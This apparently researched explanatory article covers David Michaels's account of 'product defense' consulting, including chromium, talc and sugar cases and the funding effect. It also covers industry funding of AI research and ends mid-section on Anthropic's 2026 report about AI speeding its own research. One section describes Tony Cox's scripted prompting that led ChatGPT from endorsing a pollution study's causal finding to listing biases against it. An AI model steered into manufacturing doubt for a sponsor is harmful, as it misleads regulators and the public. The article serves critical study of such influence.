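# David Michaels's account of the "product defense" industry and its application to AI lobbying

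## What is the product defense industry that David Michaels describes?

Product defense is paid scientific and technical work meant to protect a product from regulation or lawsuits by weakening the evidence against it. David Michaels, an epidemiologist and former head of the US workplace safety agency, has written two books about the consulting firms that sell this work. His cases come from cigarettes, chemicals, drugs, food and sport. Critics of AI companies have since used his account to describe how those companies respond to evidence of harm.

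Michaels encountered the industry as a regulator. He was assistant secretary of energy for environment, safety and health from 1998 to January 2001, according to his 2007 Senate testimony, *Is OSHA Working for Working People?*, and was responsible for workers in the nuclear weapons complex. Some of them worked with beryllium, a metal that increases the power of a nuclear explosion and can disable the lungs of people exposed to small amounts. The department wanted a stricter exposure limit. In *Mercenary Science*, his winter 2021–22 essay for teachers, Michaels recalls that the beryllium industry hired a firm with a long history of tobacco work to argue that the science was too uncertain to justify one. The department issued the stricter limit anyway.

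Michaels went on to George Washington University, where he wrote *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). He argues in it that the tobacco companies' methods had grown into an industry of their own, whose consultants had skewed the scientific literature on asbestos, lead, plastics and second-hand smoke. He ran the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under President Obama from 2009 to 2017, then returned to the university. In *The Triumph of Doubt*, Michaels (2020) adds newer cases, including opioids, football concussions and obesity, and draws on his years at OSHA. By then he also objected that the Trump administration was giving scientists posts at agencies they had worked to influence. He told Hiar (2020), in *Former worker safety chief targets ‘science of deception’*, that he probably would not have written the second book under another president.

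### From tobacco to consulting firms

The product defense industry's model came from cigarette companies. In December 1953, after studies had tied smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they ran a national newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", disputing the evidence and promising to pay for more research. They set up a committee to fund it. Calling for research sounded responsible, and it delayed a conclusion because a company that is still paying for studies can say that the answer is not yet known.

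In a 1969 memo outlining the strategy, a tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product" and called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. According to Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty*, tobacco companies for 50 years kept scientists on hand who would profess disbelief, sometimes under oath. Michaels calls the result manufactured doubt, which is uncertainty that an interested party creates or magnifies about a harm in order to delay action.

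The companies also found that reanalyzing other researchers' data was cheaper than running their own studies. Early research on nonsmokers married to smokers had found a 25 percent increase in lung cancer risk. Industry strategists set out to get the raw data and change the assumptions until the increase disappeared. Michaels traces the practice of commissioning such reanalyses to this episode.

Other industries could buy the same skills from consultants. Michaels names in particular Exponent, Gradient, ChemRisk and ENVIRON, which later became part of Ramboll. His evidence that they did this work is good, because their contracts and memos, many of which came out through lawsuits, are held in two public archives, one at Columbia University and the City University of New York and the other at the University of California San Francisco. The same firms worked on unrelated products. Oil companies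 and engine makers hired Gradient, Ramboll and Exponent to dispute the link between diesel exhaust and lung cancer. Gradient, Exponent and ChemRisk each worked for DuPont or 3M to defend PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals in Teflon and firefighting foam.

### Who buys, and what they get

Some manufacturers hire product defense firms directly, but often a trade association does the hiring. Michaels told Hiar that many corporate scientists have real integrity and that companies do not want to drag them into such fights, so they ask the association to take the lead. Lawyers also hire these firms. When the National Football League investigated whether the New England Patriots had deflated their footballs, its commissioner hired an attorney, who hired Exponent. Michaels (2020), in *Science for Sale*, presents this as a small, silly example of the business. Exponent found no set of environmental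 or physical causes that fully explained the loss of pressure, which helped the league's case. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later found errors in the calculations.

In Michaels's view, clients most often buy literature reviews. Consultants collect the existing studies on a chemical and decide how much weight to give each one. Because the weighting is a matter of judgment, they can favor the sponsor without falsifying any numbers. A risk assessment is more quantitative and estimates how likely harm is at each level of exposure and what level is safe. A consultant who sets the safe level above what most people encounter spares the client a cleanup or a settlement. Firms also supply expert witnesses, and some recreate decades-old exposures in a laboratory for a single lawsuit. Michaels thinks firms publish these simulations in journals mainly so that the witness can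 tell a jury the work passed peer review.

None of this has to persuade anyone that the product is safe. A US regulator that wants a stricter limit at work must first assemble evidence of the risk, and an injured plaintiff must persuade a court that the product caused the injury. If the evidence looks evenly balanced, the maker wins. Absolute certainty is rarely available in this kind of science, as Scientific American observed in an article on manufactured uncertainty, so an opponent who demands it can always find something missing. (Where the maker carries the burden, as with a new drug before approval, doubt works against the maker.)

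Product defense benefits companies by delaying regulation. A hypothetical company that earns $100 million a year from a product would recover the cost of a $5 million campaign in under three weeks of delay. Michaels accepts that product defense rarely holds up in the long run and that some companies end up paying more than early regulation would have cost them, but they still earn income from the product in the meantime.

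Talcum powder illustrates the sequence. Around 2000, advisers to the US National Toxicology Program considered listing talc contaminated with asbestos-like fibers as a cause of cancer. Johnson & Johnson and other companies hired consultants to question the studies. An internal memo about the campaign included the line "Time to come up with more confusion!" The program dropped the proposal in 2005, and Johnson & Johnson sold its talc-based baby powder in North America until 2020. By then thousands of women with ovarian cancer were suing, and 22 of them won an award that courts reduced to $2.1 billion. The memo proves that the campaign was meant to create confusion, but Michaels's claim that it caused the program's decision is an inference, though a reasonable one.

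### Sugar and silica

In the sugar case, the industry worked through a nonprofit, the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which was founded by a Coca-Cola executive. Its stated mission is transparent research for a healthier world. Backed by food and drink companies, ILSI cast doubt on US sugar guidelines and on the association between sugar and obesity. In 2019, researchers who had analyzed ILSI's documents concluded that it was a front group, an organization that advances an industry's interests while hiding the industry's role, and that it was working to influence food policy worldwide. Michaels relies on their analysis, which is evidence of ILSI's purpose. Readers would still have to check separately whether ILSI's criticisms of the guidelines were sound.

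Breathing silica dust, which comes off cut stone and concrete, can cause a lung-scarring disease called silicosis. When OSHA under Michaels moved to tighten the workplace limit on silica, the affected industries and their consultants fought the change. An expert for American chemical manufacturers argued that OSHA had not adequately shown that silica exposure causes silicosis. Kirshenbaum (2020), in *The art of misleading the public*, singles out this episode as one of the most memorable in Michaels's book. Michaels replied that silica is, by definition, the only cause of silicosis. The campaign failed, and OSHA issued the stricter rule in 2016.

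Michaels is describing an attack on his own rule, and the story shows the opposition's case at its weakest. He writes that the harder question in such cases is how much exposure, over how long, causes the damage. An honest expert could well dispute OSHA's answer.

### Tony Cox's AI tool

The industry's newest product is software. Louis Anthony "Tony" Cox Jr. is a risk analyst in Denver who has worked for the oil, chemical and healthcare industries and for government agencies. In 2017 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) appointed him to its advisory committee on clean air, which he later led. Two air pollution researchers, Gretchen Goldman and Francesca Dominici, wrote in *Science* in 2019 that he was ignoring the consensus on smog and fine particles. Cox replied in the Los Angeles Times (*Top advisor to Trump’s EPA is called out in major journal*, 2019) that he wanted particle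 research to meet the same standards as other applied science.

Cox (2023), in *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning*, describes a program that guides a large language model such as ChatGPT through a scientific paper. The program follows a script in which the model reviews the study design, then the data analysis, and later the abstract, with summaries of its earlier answers added to later prompts. The program then produces a table of limitations and recommended changes. Cox presents it as a constructive way to help authors, and perhaps reviewers and editors, state causal claims with proper care. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical makers, gave Cox's firm seed money in 2022 and 2023. The paper's disclosure attributes all research questions and conclusions to Cox alone.

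Cox's main test case was a study of 68.5 million people on Medicare, in which Wu and colleagues found that cutting fine particles by 10 micrograms per cubic meter lowers the risk of death by 6 to 7 percent. After a discussion of the study's design and of the Bradford Hill considerations, a standard checklist for judging whether an association is causal, ChatGPT answered that the study gave strong evidence of causation. Cox then questioned it more closely, section by section, and it produced a long table of possible biases and suggested "a more measured policy recommendation". Both answers appear in Cox's own paper. Epidemiologists do worry about the biases in the table, but every observational study is open to some of them, and many entries don't estimate how much the bias would change the result. A program designed to look for limitations will find some in any observational study, so it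 matters a good deal which studies people choose to run through it.

Critics fear something close to this. Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* summarizes their case that the tool may automate an old industry tactic, and that emails obtained by the Energy and Policy Institute show Cox working closely with industry groups, including Exxon and Chevron. Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer who once chaired the same EPA committee, says that science denial often sounds convincing because it contains valid points, but that it overemphasizes these and omits others. Cox describes a very different aim. In the Council's project summary, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a “Causal Research Assistant”*, he writes of separating what the data show from assumptions and preconceptions. He also says the tool is intended for "product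 stewardship and regulatory decision making", in which the sponsor has an obvious stake.

The documented uses are modest. The journal *Risk Analysis* has run a related screening tool since January 2025 to tell authors whether a draft suits the journal. *Can AI help authors prepare better risk science manuscripts?* (Cox, Aven, Guikema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program that criticizes methods got ratings from strongly positive to strongly negative in a small trial. A pilot at another journal ended early because too few people took part. *An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles* (Cox, 2025) extends the method to groups of studies that disagree, using four papers on formaldehyde and leukemia as the example. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) uses language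 models for the opposite purpose, to look for company ties in cancer research on benzene, cobalt and aspartame.

### Objections and replies

Michaels acknowledges that product defense studies are not necessarily wrong and that challenging received wisdom is part of how science advances. But he also writes that reviews by conflicted consultants are tainted and "should be discarded", which goes further than this acknowledgment allows. He cites the funding effect, in which sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that favor the sponsor more often than independent studies do. The effect need not involve fraud. When patients on the painkiller Vioxx had more than twice as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, cardiologists associated with Vioxx's maker, Merck, concluded that naproxen protected the heart. A later trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx was the cause.

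Still, the funding effect describes an average across studies. It justifies suspicion of a sponsored study and a close look at its design, but it doesn't show that the study is false, as one of Michaels's own examples illustrates. The American Petroleum Institute hired ChemRisk to answer government research linking low benzene exposure to leukemia, and ChemRisk produced much higher estimates of what the workers had breathed. According to Michaels, the new study failed because exposures that high would have poisoned many of the workers, a flaw that did not depend on who funded it.

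Michaels notes that much of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits and careless mistakes. Companies that challenged a bad study and turned out to be right leave less of this evidence behind, so his cases cannot be used to estimate how often paid critics are wrong.

The firms routinely defend their work in disclosures attached to their papers, which acknowledge that a scientist may testify for companies but describe the research as independent of those companies. Michaels calls this a charade because the firm almost certainly paid for the research with the companies' fees.

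Plaintiffs also pay experts. Schleiter (2010), in *Silicone Breast Implant Litigation*, recounts that lawsuits over silicone breast implants brought in millions of dollars in the 1990s with the help of doctors who had minimal scientific evidence. One maker, Dow Corning, agreed in 1998 to pay women $3.2 billion, according to Fox News' *Obama's OSHA Nominee Will Be Bad for Business, Critics Say*. Michaels, who has been a paid witness himself, told Hiar that since leaving OSHA he had worked on three cases for defense firms and three for plaintiffs, and that he tries to give the same answers whoever hires him.

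Money from the implant litigation also funded some of Michaels's own work. At George Washington University he directed the Project on Scientific Knowledge and Public Policy (SKAPP), which studied how courts and regulators use science. Its past funders included the Common Benefit Trust, a fund set up under a court order in the implant cases, according to ISHN's *OSHA nominee Michaels wages fight against industry misuse of science*. Steven Milloy, who runs JunkScience.com, charged that the trust existed to pay plaintiffs' lawyers for their services and expenses and that some of its money was "diverted" to launch SKAPP. ISHN reported the accusation in *OSHA chief nominee Michaels will push junk science agenda argues attorney blogger* when Obama nominated Michaels in 2009. Two business lobbies, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, asked for a hearing on this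 and other matters, according to ISHN's *Senate set to rubber stamp OSHA nominee Dr. David Michaels*.

SKAPP disclosed the source of its money in its own publications, and its stated policy was to give funders no advance notice and no opportunity for review. That policy partly meets the standard Michaels sets for industry, under which companies should pay for safety studies but have no say in the questions, investigators, methods or reporting. The money was still not neutral, because plaintiffs' lawyers gain when courts admit more expert testimony. A fund created through their litigation supported a project whose director was a prominent critic of the defendants' experts.

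## How does a product defense campaign change what the evidence seems to show?

A campaign can change what the evidence seems to show without altering any measurements, because choices about which workers to study, how to group them and which results to give the regulator can each hide a real risk. Hexavalent chromium is a well-documented example. Manufacturers use this form of the metal in chrome plating, alloys and pigments, and it causes lung cancer in workers who inhale it. *Selected science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) reconstructed the industry's campaign largely from its own minutes, contracts and reports. Michaels was directing SKAPP at the time, and Celeste Monforton was his colleague there. Peter Lurie worked for the advocacy group Public Citizen and was not neutral, as he disclosed, because the group had sued to get a stricter rule.

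### The plan to forestall a rule

For decades the US limit on hexavalent chromium in workplace air was 52 micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³). A standards institute had recommended that level in 1943 to prevent holes in workers' nasal passages, and OSHA adopted it without formal review in 1971. The limit was not based on cancer risk, although researchers had linked chromium to lung cancer by about 1950. In 1993 Public Citizen and a chemical workers' union petitioned OSHA for a limit of 0.25 µg/m³. The head of OSHA agreed the next year that "clear evidence" showed excess lung cancer risk at the old limit, but the agency proposed no new limit. Two lawsuits followed. The industry's trade association, the Chrome Coalition, intervened on OSHA's side to oppose a change, and a federal appeals court eventually ordered the agency to issue a rule by early 2006.

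The industry had started preparing ten years earlier. In February 1996 the coalition met scientists from ChemRisk, one of the consulting firms Michaels names in his books. They proposed to obtain the raw data from an unpublished EPA-funded study and analyze them "to forestall the [OSHA] rulemaking". In one document, the coalition conceded that hiring the consultants was expensive and might not work, but warned that waiting would make the task harder. The coalition paid both ChemRisk and Exponent through its lawyers. According to the ChemRisk agreement, this was to keep information, opinion and data confidential under attorney-client privilege as far as the law allowed.

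According to Public Citizen, the industry meanwhile insisted that OSHA issue no rule until the EPA study was out. The study appeared in August 2000. Herman Gibb of the EPA and his colleagues had followed 2,357 men who worked at a Baltimore chromate plant, using about 70,000 air measurements and smoking histories for most of the men. They found a lung cancer risk 1.57 times the normal level in a group whose exposure, averaged over a 45-year working life, was just above the 0.25 µg/m³ limit the petitioners wanted.

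Exponent produced two critiques for the industry. One used a "simulated cohort" of imaginary workers, generated by computer from the study's published averages, standard deviations and ranges. These figures don't link each man's exposure to how he died, so the simulation could not reproduce the real workers' histories. The other reanalyzed the raw data, which Exponent obtained through a freedom of information request. It sorted the men into six groups by their highest average annual exposure, and only the group above about 95 µg/m³ had a statistically significant excess of lung cancer. That result could suggest a threshold below which chromium does no harm.

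OSHA (2006) rejected this reading in its final rule. Every group above 3.7 µg/m³ had more lung cancer deaths than expected, and the agency concluded that most were too small to show the excess reliably. Robert Park of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the government's research agency for workplace hazards, had explained the problem at a hearing. If an analyst divides workers into enough groups, he said, the results for the lowest-exposure groups will be statistically insignificant in any finite study, whether or not a threshold exists.

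Reanalysis had some value here. When Exponent used the same data to estimate risk over a working life, its results were similar to those of the government institute and OSHA's contractor. OSHA called its access to the data and to several analysts' reanalyses "a tremendous advantage". The weak step was treating a statistically insignificant result from a small group as a sign of safety.

### The industry's own study

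In 1998 the industry commissioned its own study from the epidemiologist Kenneth Mundt, whose firm was later bought by ENVIRON. The sponsors did so largely because they feared that OSHA would lower the limit, according to the EPA Environmental Appeals Board's *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc* (2015). Mundt's team studied workers at two American and two German plants with modern, lower-exposure processes. Earlier studies of such plants had been too small to support firm conclusions, and the protocol described combining all four plants as a way "to improve statistical power". Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists.

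The team delivered its final report in September 2002. One of its main measures was the standardized mortality ratio, the number of deaths among the workers divided by the number expected if they had died at the rates of a comparison population. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Because chance affects any count of deaths, researchers also give a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. By convention, they call an excess statistically significant if the whole interval lies above 1.

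For lung cancer, Mundt's team calculated a ratio of 1.66 (interval 1.08 to 2.46) using German national and US state death rates. When the team used German state rates instead of the national ones, the ratio was 1.37 (0.89 to 2.03). The overall excess was therefore significant with the first comparison population but not with the second.

Comparing the workers with each other gave a stronger result. The odds of dying of lung cancer are the number of workers who died of it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Compared with the least exposed workers, the intermediate group had an odds ratio of 4.9 (1.5 to 16.0) and the high group 20.2 (6.2 to 65.4). Adjusting for smoking did not change the results. The intermediate group had only nine deaths and the high group ten, so the size of the increase is very uncertain, but both intervals lie entirely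 above 1.

Michaels and colleagues put the intermediate group's exposure at 1.2 to 5.8 µg/m³, close to the limit of 1 µg/m³ that OSHA would propose in 2004. These figures are averages over a 45-year working life. The report had grouped workers by cumulative chromium in urine, with boundaries at 40 and 200 µg/L-years. Michaels's team divided these by 0.77, the industry's factor for converting urine levels to air levels, and then by 45 years, so 200 becomes about 5.8. A worker who reached the same total in 15 years would have breathed air with three times that concentration. OSHA estimates risk over a 45-year working life, so the conversion is reasonable if total dose is what matters, but it does not describe the air in the plants. Average levels in the German plants had been about 35 µg/m³ in the mid-1970s and 5 µg/m³ in the 1990s.

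OSHA asked the public for chromium studies in August 2002, weeks before Mundt's team finished. It asked again with its 2004 proposal, this time specifically for data on low-exposure workers and an update on one of the American plants Mundt's team had studied. At the hearings in early 2005, industry witnesses repeatedly criticized OSHA for relying on data from workers with high exposures, but none of them mentioned the four-plant report. Elementis, a chromium manufacturer that had received the report in October 2002, sent OSHA several comments criticizing OSHA's use of the EPA study and did not mention the report either.

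### Splitting and regrouping

Mundt's team never published the four-plant study as a whole. The results appeared in two journal papers, one in 2005 on the American plants and one in 2006 on the German plants.

Splitting a study can hide a significant result without removing any data. Suppose, using invented counts, that 24 workers in a combined study died of lung cancer when 14.4 deaths were expected. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.67, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.07 to 2.48, so the excess is statistically significant. If the study is divided into two equal halves, each has 12 deaths against 7.2 expected. The ratio in each half is still 1.67, but the interval widens to about 0.86 to 2.91. Because that interval includes 1, neither half shows a significant excess.

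The real split was much less even. The American paper covered 617 workers and three lung cancer deaths, against 3.59 expected. A UK government table of chromium studies lists the ratio of observed to expected deaths as 0.84, with an interval of 0.17 to 2.44, which is consistent with either a large protective effect or more than twice the normal risk. Dweck, Lurie, Michaels and colleagues (2005), in *Hexavalent Chromium Study's Unjustified Conclusions*, calculated that nine workers would have had to die of lung cancer before the excess became significant. That would be a ratio of 2.4, higher than the 2.24 found among even the most heavily exposed workers in the EPA study.

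The American study had other weaknesses. Lung cancer usually takes 20 years or more to appear, and the researchers had followed workers at one plant for an average of only ten years. Deaths from all causes were 41 percent below the expected number, a sign of the healthy worker effect, in which employed people are healthier than the population they are compared with. Mundt's team wrote that the improved plants might explain why they found no elevated risk, but that only longer follow-up could confirm this.

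The German paper covered 22 lung cancer deaths and reported a ratio of 1.48 (0.93 to 2.25), also not significant. Splitting the study does not fully explain the change from the unpublished report. Together the two papers cover 25 lung cancer deaths against roughly 18.5 expected, a ratio of about 1.35 (about 0.88 to 2.00), which is close to the report's lower figure of 1.37. Combining the published results would therefore not have restored the significant 1.66. Either the comparison rates also mattered or the papers covered slightly different workers.

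The regrouping had a clearer effect. In the German paper, the researchers merged the low and intermediate groups into a single baseline.

| Exposure group (lifetime average) | Odds ratio in the unpublished four-plant report | Odds ratio in the German paper |
|---|---|---|
| Low (under 1.2 µg/m³) | Baseline | Part of the baseline |
| Intermediate (1.2 to under 5.8 µg/m³) | 4.9 (1.5–16.0) | Part of the baseline |
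| High (5.8 µg/m³ and above) | 20.2 (6.2–65.4) | 6.9 (2.6–18.2) |

Once workers with intermediate exposure are included in the baseline, nobody can see whether their risk is raised. Any extra deaths among them also raise the baseline, which makes the high-exposure group look less unusual. The German paper suggested a possible threshold but acknowledged that it had too few cases to demonstrate one clearly.

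Trade associations used both halves before the comment period closed in April 2005. The plastics industry's association told OSHA it had learned that workers at the German plants had excess lung cancer only in the highest exposure group, but it supplied no data. The specialty steel association wrote that it had "recently" learned of the American study and warned that ignoring it would be "arbitrary and capricious", a legal ground for overturning a rule. Kate McMahon-Lohrer, one of the lawyers who submitted the steel association's brief, also represented the chromium industry's coalition.

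Michaels's team found the original report by luck. The Industrial Health Foundation, the nonprofit that had managed the study for the industry, went bankrupt, and chromium trade groups went to court to claim its files. The team found the hearing notice through an internet search, and parties to the bankruptcy gave them the protocol and the final report. The team passed both to OSHA in June 2005.

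### The researchers' defense

In a reply in the journal, Mundt's team said that another journal had rejected the German part. They defended leaving it out of the American paper because the American plants had measured chromium in air and the German plants had measured it in urine. According to CorpWatch's *Chromium Evidence Buried, Report Says*, Mundt also told a reporter that he was under no pressure from his sponsors to doctor the data. He had no explanation when the reporter asked why he had merged groups that contained few deaths, though researchers can have good reasons to do so.

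Michaels, Lurie and Monforton (2006), in *Lung Cancer Mortality in the German Chromate Industry, 1958 to 1998*, replied that the measurements had differed from the start. The protocol had called for combining the plants anyway, and the final report had combined them using a conversion factor that the German paper cited. The researchers split the study only after they knew the results.

OSHA's final rule partly supports Mundt. The agency saw no credible way to convert chromium in urine to chromium in air, and thought trying would add uncertainty. This is a fair objection to the exact exposure levels in the combined study. But it doesn't explain the regrouping, because the German paper used urine measurements throughout and could have kept the three groups.

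McMahon-Lohrer called the accusation that the industry had hidden data false and misleading. She told Frazer, for *Shiny Science* (2006), that OSHA did get the study, from Public Citizen, and that it did not change the agency's conclusions about risk. She had also said that OSHA would not have accepted the research before peer review. Michaels answered that regulators want all relevant data and know how to give unreviewed work less weight.

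She was right that the study changed little. OSHA preferred the EPA study, which included 122 lung cancer deaths, compared with 22 at the German plants. It also rejected the industry's suggestion that a threshold existed because the German data were too sparse to support one. But the report reached OSHA only because outsiders had found it, and the agency noted that it came too late for the public to comment.

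The EPA later tried to fine Elementis $2,571,800 for failing to report the study under a law that requires chemical makers to disclose evidence of substantial risk. The EPA Environmental Appeals Board reversed the penalty in 2015 because EPA guidance exempted findings that merely corroborated a well-established harm, and lung cancer from chromium was already well established. Compared with outside populations, workers in the four-plant study had a significant excess of lung cancer only at a cumulative dose about 20 times the lowest at which the EPA study had found one. The board added that without the guidance, withholding the study would have violated the plain language of the law.

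### The limit OSHA set

OSHA issued its rule on February 28, 2006, with a limit of 5 µg/m³, about a tenth of the old limit but five times the one it had proposed. The agency estimated that 45 years of exposure would cause 101 to 351 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit, 10 to 45 at the new limit, and 2 to 9 at the proposed one.

OSHA said that 5 µg/m³ was the lowest technologically and economically feasible limit. Industry representatives had told it that a limit of 1 µg/m³ would cost more than $5 billion a year and close over half of the country's electroplating shops. The argument about cost therefore seems to have weakened the rule more than the scientific dispute, which the industry mostly lost. The campaign may have helped delay the rule, but OSHA had also repeatedly postponed it on its own.

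### How strong is the funding effect?

The chromium case involves only one group of sponsored researchers. Systematic reviews, which collect studies by a fixed method, can test whether sponsorship generally shifts results, though most of the evidence concerns medicine. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarizes a systematic review by the Cochrane Collaboration of 48 papers comparing drug and device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies more often reported that a treatment worked and less often found harms.

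*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives figures for 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92.1 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80.1 percent of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9 (1.5 to 5.4), which sounds larger than a gap of 12 percentage points because odds rise steeply as percentages approach 100. Part of the gap could arise because companies fund the trials they expect to succeed.

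*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibers. Yet 32 of 40 industry-sponsored trials (80 percent) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of 11 independent ones (64 percent). With only 11 independent trials, the review had little chance of detecting a real difference, so it is poor evidence that funding had no effect. Small numbers also made the three deaths poor evidence that chromium was safe.

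The funding effect appears to be real in drug research, though its size varies. Extending it to studies of workplace chemicals is an inference, but a plausible one, because sponsors there have similar incentives and researchers make similar choices.

### Five features and a disclosure test

Five features summarize the product defense campaigns that Michaels describes:

1. Evidence of harm threatens a product.
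2. The maker pays outside experts.
3. The maker controls the data or their publication.
4. Someone reanalyzes the results or releases them selectively.
5. The results go to a regulator or court with the maker's role obscured.

The chromium documents establish most of this, but are weakest on the maker's control over publication. The sponsors had the full report and did not give it to OSHA, but no document shows that they ordered the split or the regrouping, and Mundt denied any pressure. The payments through lawyers and the steel association's brief show more clearly than the published papers how the sponsors' role was obscured.

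A campaign can lack some of these features. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, checked 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M about PFAS for six known ways industries influence science. They found that the companies had suppressed unfavorable research and distorted public discussion, but the documents contained no evidence that they had funded favorable studies. A company that keeps its own findings secret may have little need to fund favorable studies.

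Michaels and colleagues proposed that anyone who submits a study to a regulator should have to answer two questions. Could the researchers present or publish their findings without the sponsor's consent or influence? Has the party submitted all the relevant data it has, peer-reviewed or not? The first question is based on a policy of thirteen leading medical journals, which had stopped accepting studies whose contracts denied researchers the right to publish. The second would correct an imbalance in the chromium case, in which the industry had a legal right to the EPA's raw data but OSHA could only ask for the industry's.

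The industry would have failed the second question, because it had the four-plant report throughout the rulemaking. Mundt's denial of pressure does not settle the first question, whether he was free to publish without his sponsors' consent. If the industry had submitted the report in 2002, OSHA could have compared its three exposure groups with the two in the German paper and asked about the difference. The test would be less effective against a study that was too small or too short from the start, because its sponsor could submit all of it and still have nothing alarming to disclose.

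## Do AI companies fund and control research in the same way?

AI companies fund and control research only partly in the same way as the product defense industry. Technology companies fund many of the academics who study their products, and they decide what outsiders can see of their data and models. Researchers have so far counted the financial ties but have not tested whether they change results. AI companies' clearest power over research comes from controlling access. Some evaluators of unreleased AI models take no fee, but they need the company's permission to examine the models and to publish much of the evidence.

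### Money for university research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) identifies four goals that cigarette companies pursued by funding universities: to look socially responsible, to influence what universities did, to steer the questions that individual scientists asked, and to find sympathetic academics they could use. It then looks for the same pattern among 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

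Documents released in litigation show how the tobacco companies steered research. Their research council boasted in 1986 that it had supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers, but most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive or smoking was dangerous. They paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. The council shaped the literature by choosing what to pay for, so no scientist had to falsify anything.

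The Abdallas checked the published CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from technology companies. They counted professors as funded if they had ever won a grant or award from one of the companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, the companies had funded 77 (52 percent). Among professors with at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, they had funded 19 of 33 (58 percent). When the Abdallas also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, the number of AI ethics professors with ties to the companies rose to 32 of 33 (97 percent).

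The 97 percent leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose websites gave too little information. If they are included, the share with any tie is at least 65 percent, and the share with direct funding is between 39 and 71 percent. A single internship many years ago also counts as a tie. The companies had funded ethics researchers no more often than AI researchers in general, of whom 48 out of 83, also 58 percent, had received money. The field therefore seems to rely heavily on company money, and the companies don't seem to have singled out its critics for funding.

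The Abdallas did not allege such a campaign. They wrote that they could not prove that technology companies were intentionally trying to influence academia, because no litigation had opened the companies' files as it had opened the tobacco industry's. Their argument is that the money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to, since professors who need grants will favor questions that funders like. This is plausible, but they counted professors and did not compare what funded and unfunded ones wrote. (Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had been an intern at Google, which under his own broader definition is a tie.)

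A newer study covers social media rather than AI models, though some of the same companies make both. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken their money or collaborated with their employees, and counted only ties within each journal's disclosure window of three to five years. They found such ties for 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent disclosed any link to industry in the published text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

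These figures probably miss a lot of funding. When the team checked journal editors' CVs against the public records, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. But a paper counts as having a tie if even one author has one, and only 21 percent of individual authors did. The team also estimates that about 80 percent of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. That estimate assumes anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who agreed to be named, and it measures ties rather than influence.

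The study comes closest to measuring an effect of industry ties in its analysis of subject matter. Bak-Coleman's team sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cited. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of platforms. This somewhat resembles the tobacco council's interest in pet birds, because studying careless users draws attention away from the product. But the companies may simply have supported people who already studied misinformation, and the team acknowledges that it cannot distinguish these explanations with its data. The team also did not test whether papers with industry ties reached friendlier conclusions than independent papers on the same subject.

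In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch (2025) found that industry funds a growing number of AI papers, and that these papers have a higher citation impact than unfunded ones and are more insular in what they cite. These findings are evidence that industry is prominent in AI research, but not that its funding influences results. Such influence would also be harder to detect than in medicine, because a drug trial either favors the drug or doesn't, while many papers on AI ethics have no result that plainly favors a company.

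Some individual cases look more like product defense. Abdalla and Abdalla write that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it. Their source is a report by a nonprofit, the Campaign for Accountability. Google replied that the nonprofit took money from Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, though both complaints about funding can be true. The Abdallas also describe a former member of Google's policy and public relations staff who recalled deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Hiding who paid for a study is one of the five features of a product defense campaign, but the Abdallas do not say that the paper Schmidt cited disputed evidence of harm, and two of their related examples concern antitrust law.

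### What companies do with their own findings

A company's own staff often know the most about its products, so its rules for publishing their work can matter more than its grants. The Abdallas cite internal documents, reported by Reuters in 2020, in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. The scientists also had to consult the policy and public relations teams on certain topics, including the effects of AI. An instruction about tone goes further than a reasonable check for trade secrets, because readers can't tell which results the scientists would have described differently. The Abdallas suspect that Google's university grants may undergo similar review, but they offer no evidence for this.

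The best-documented recent example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2026 it published a report on the risks of its models, including a section on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could improve faster than people can learn to control it. Anthropic said publicly that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also showed a private version to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models.

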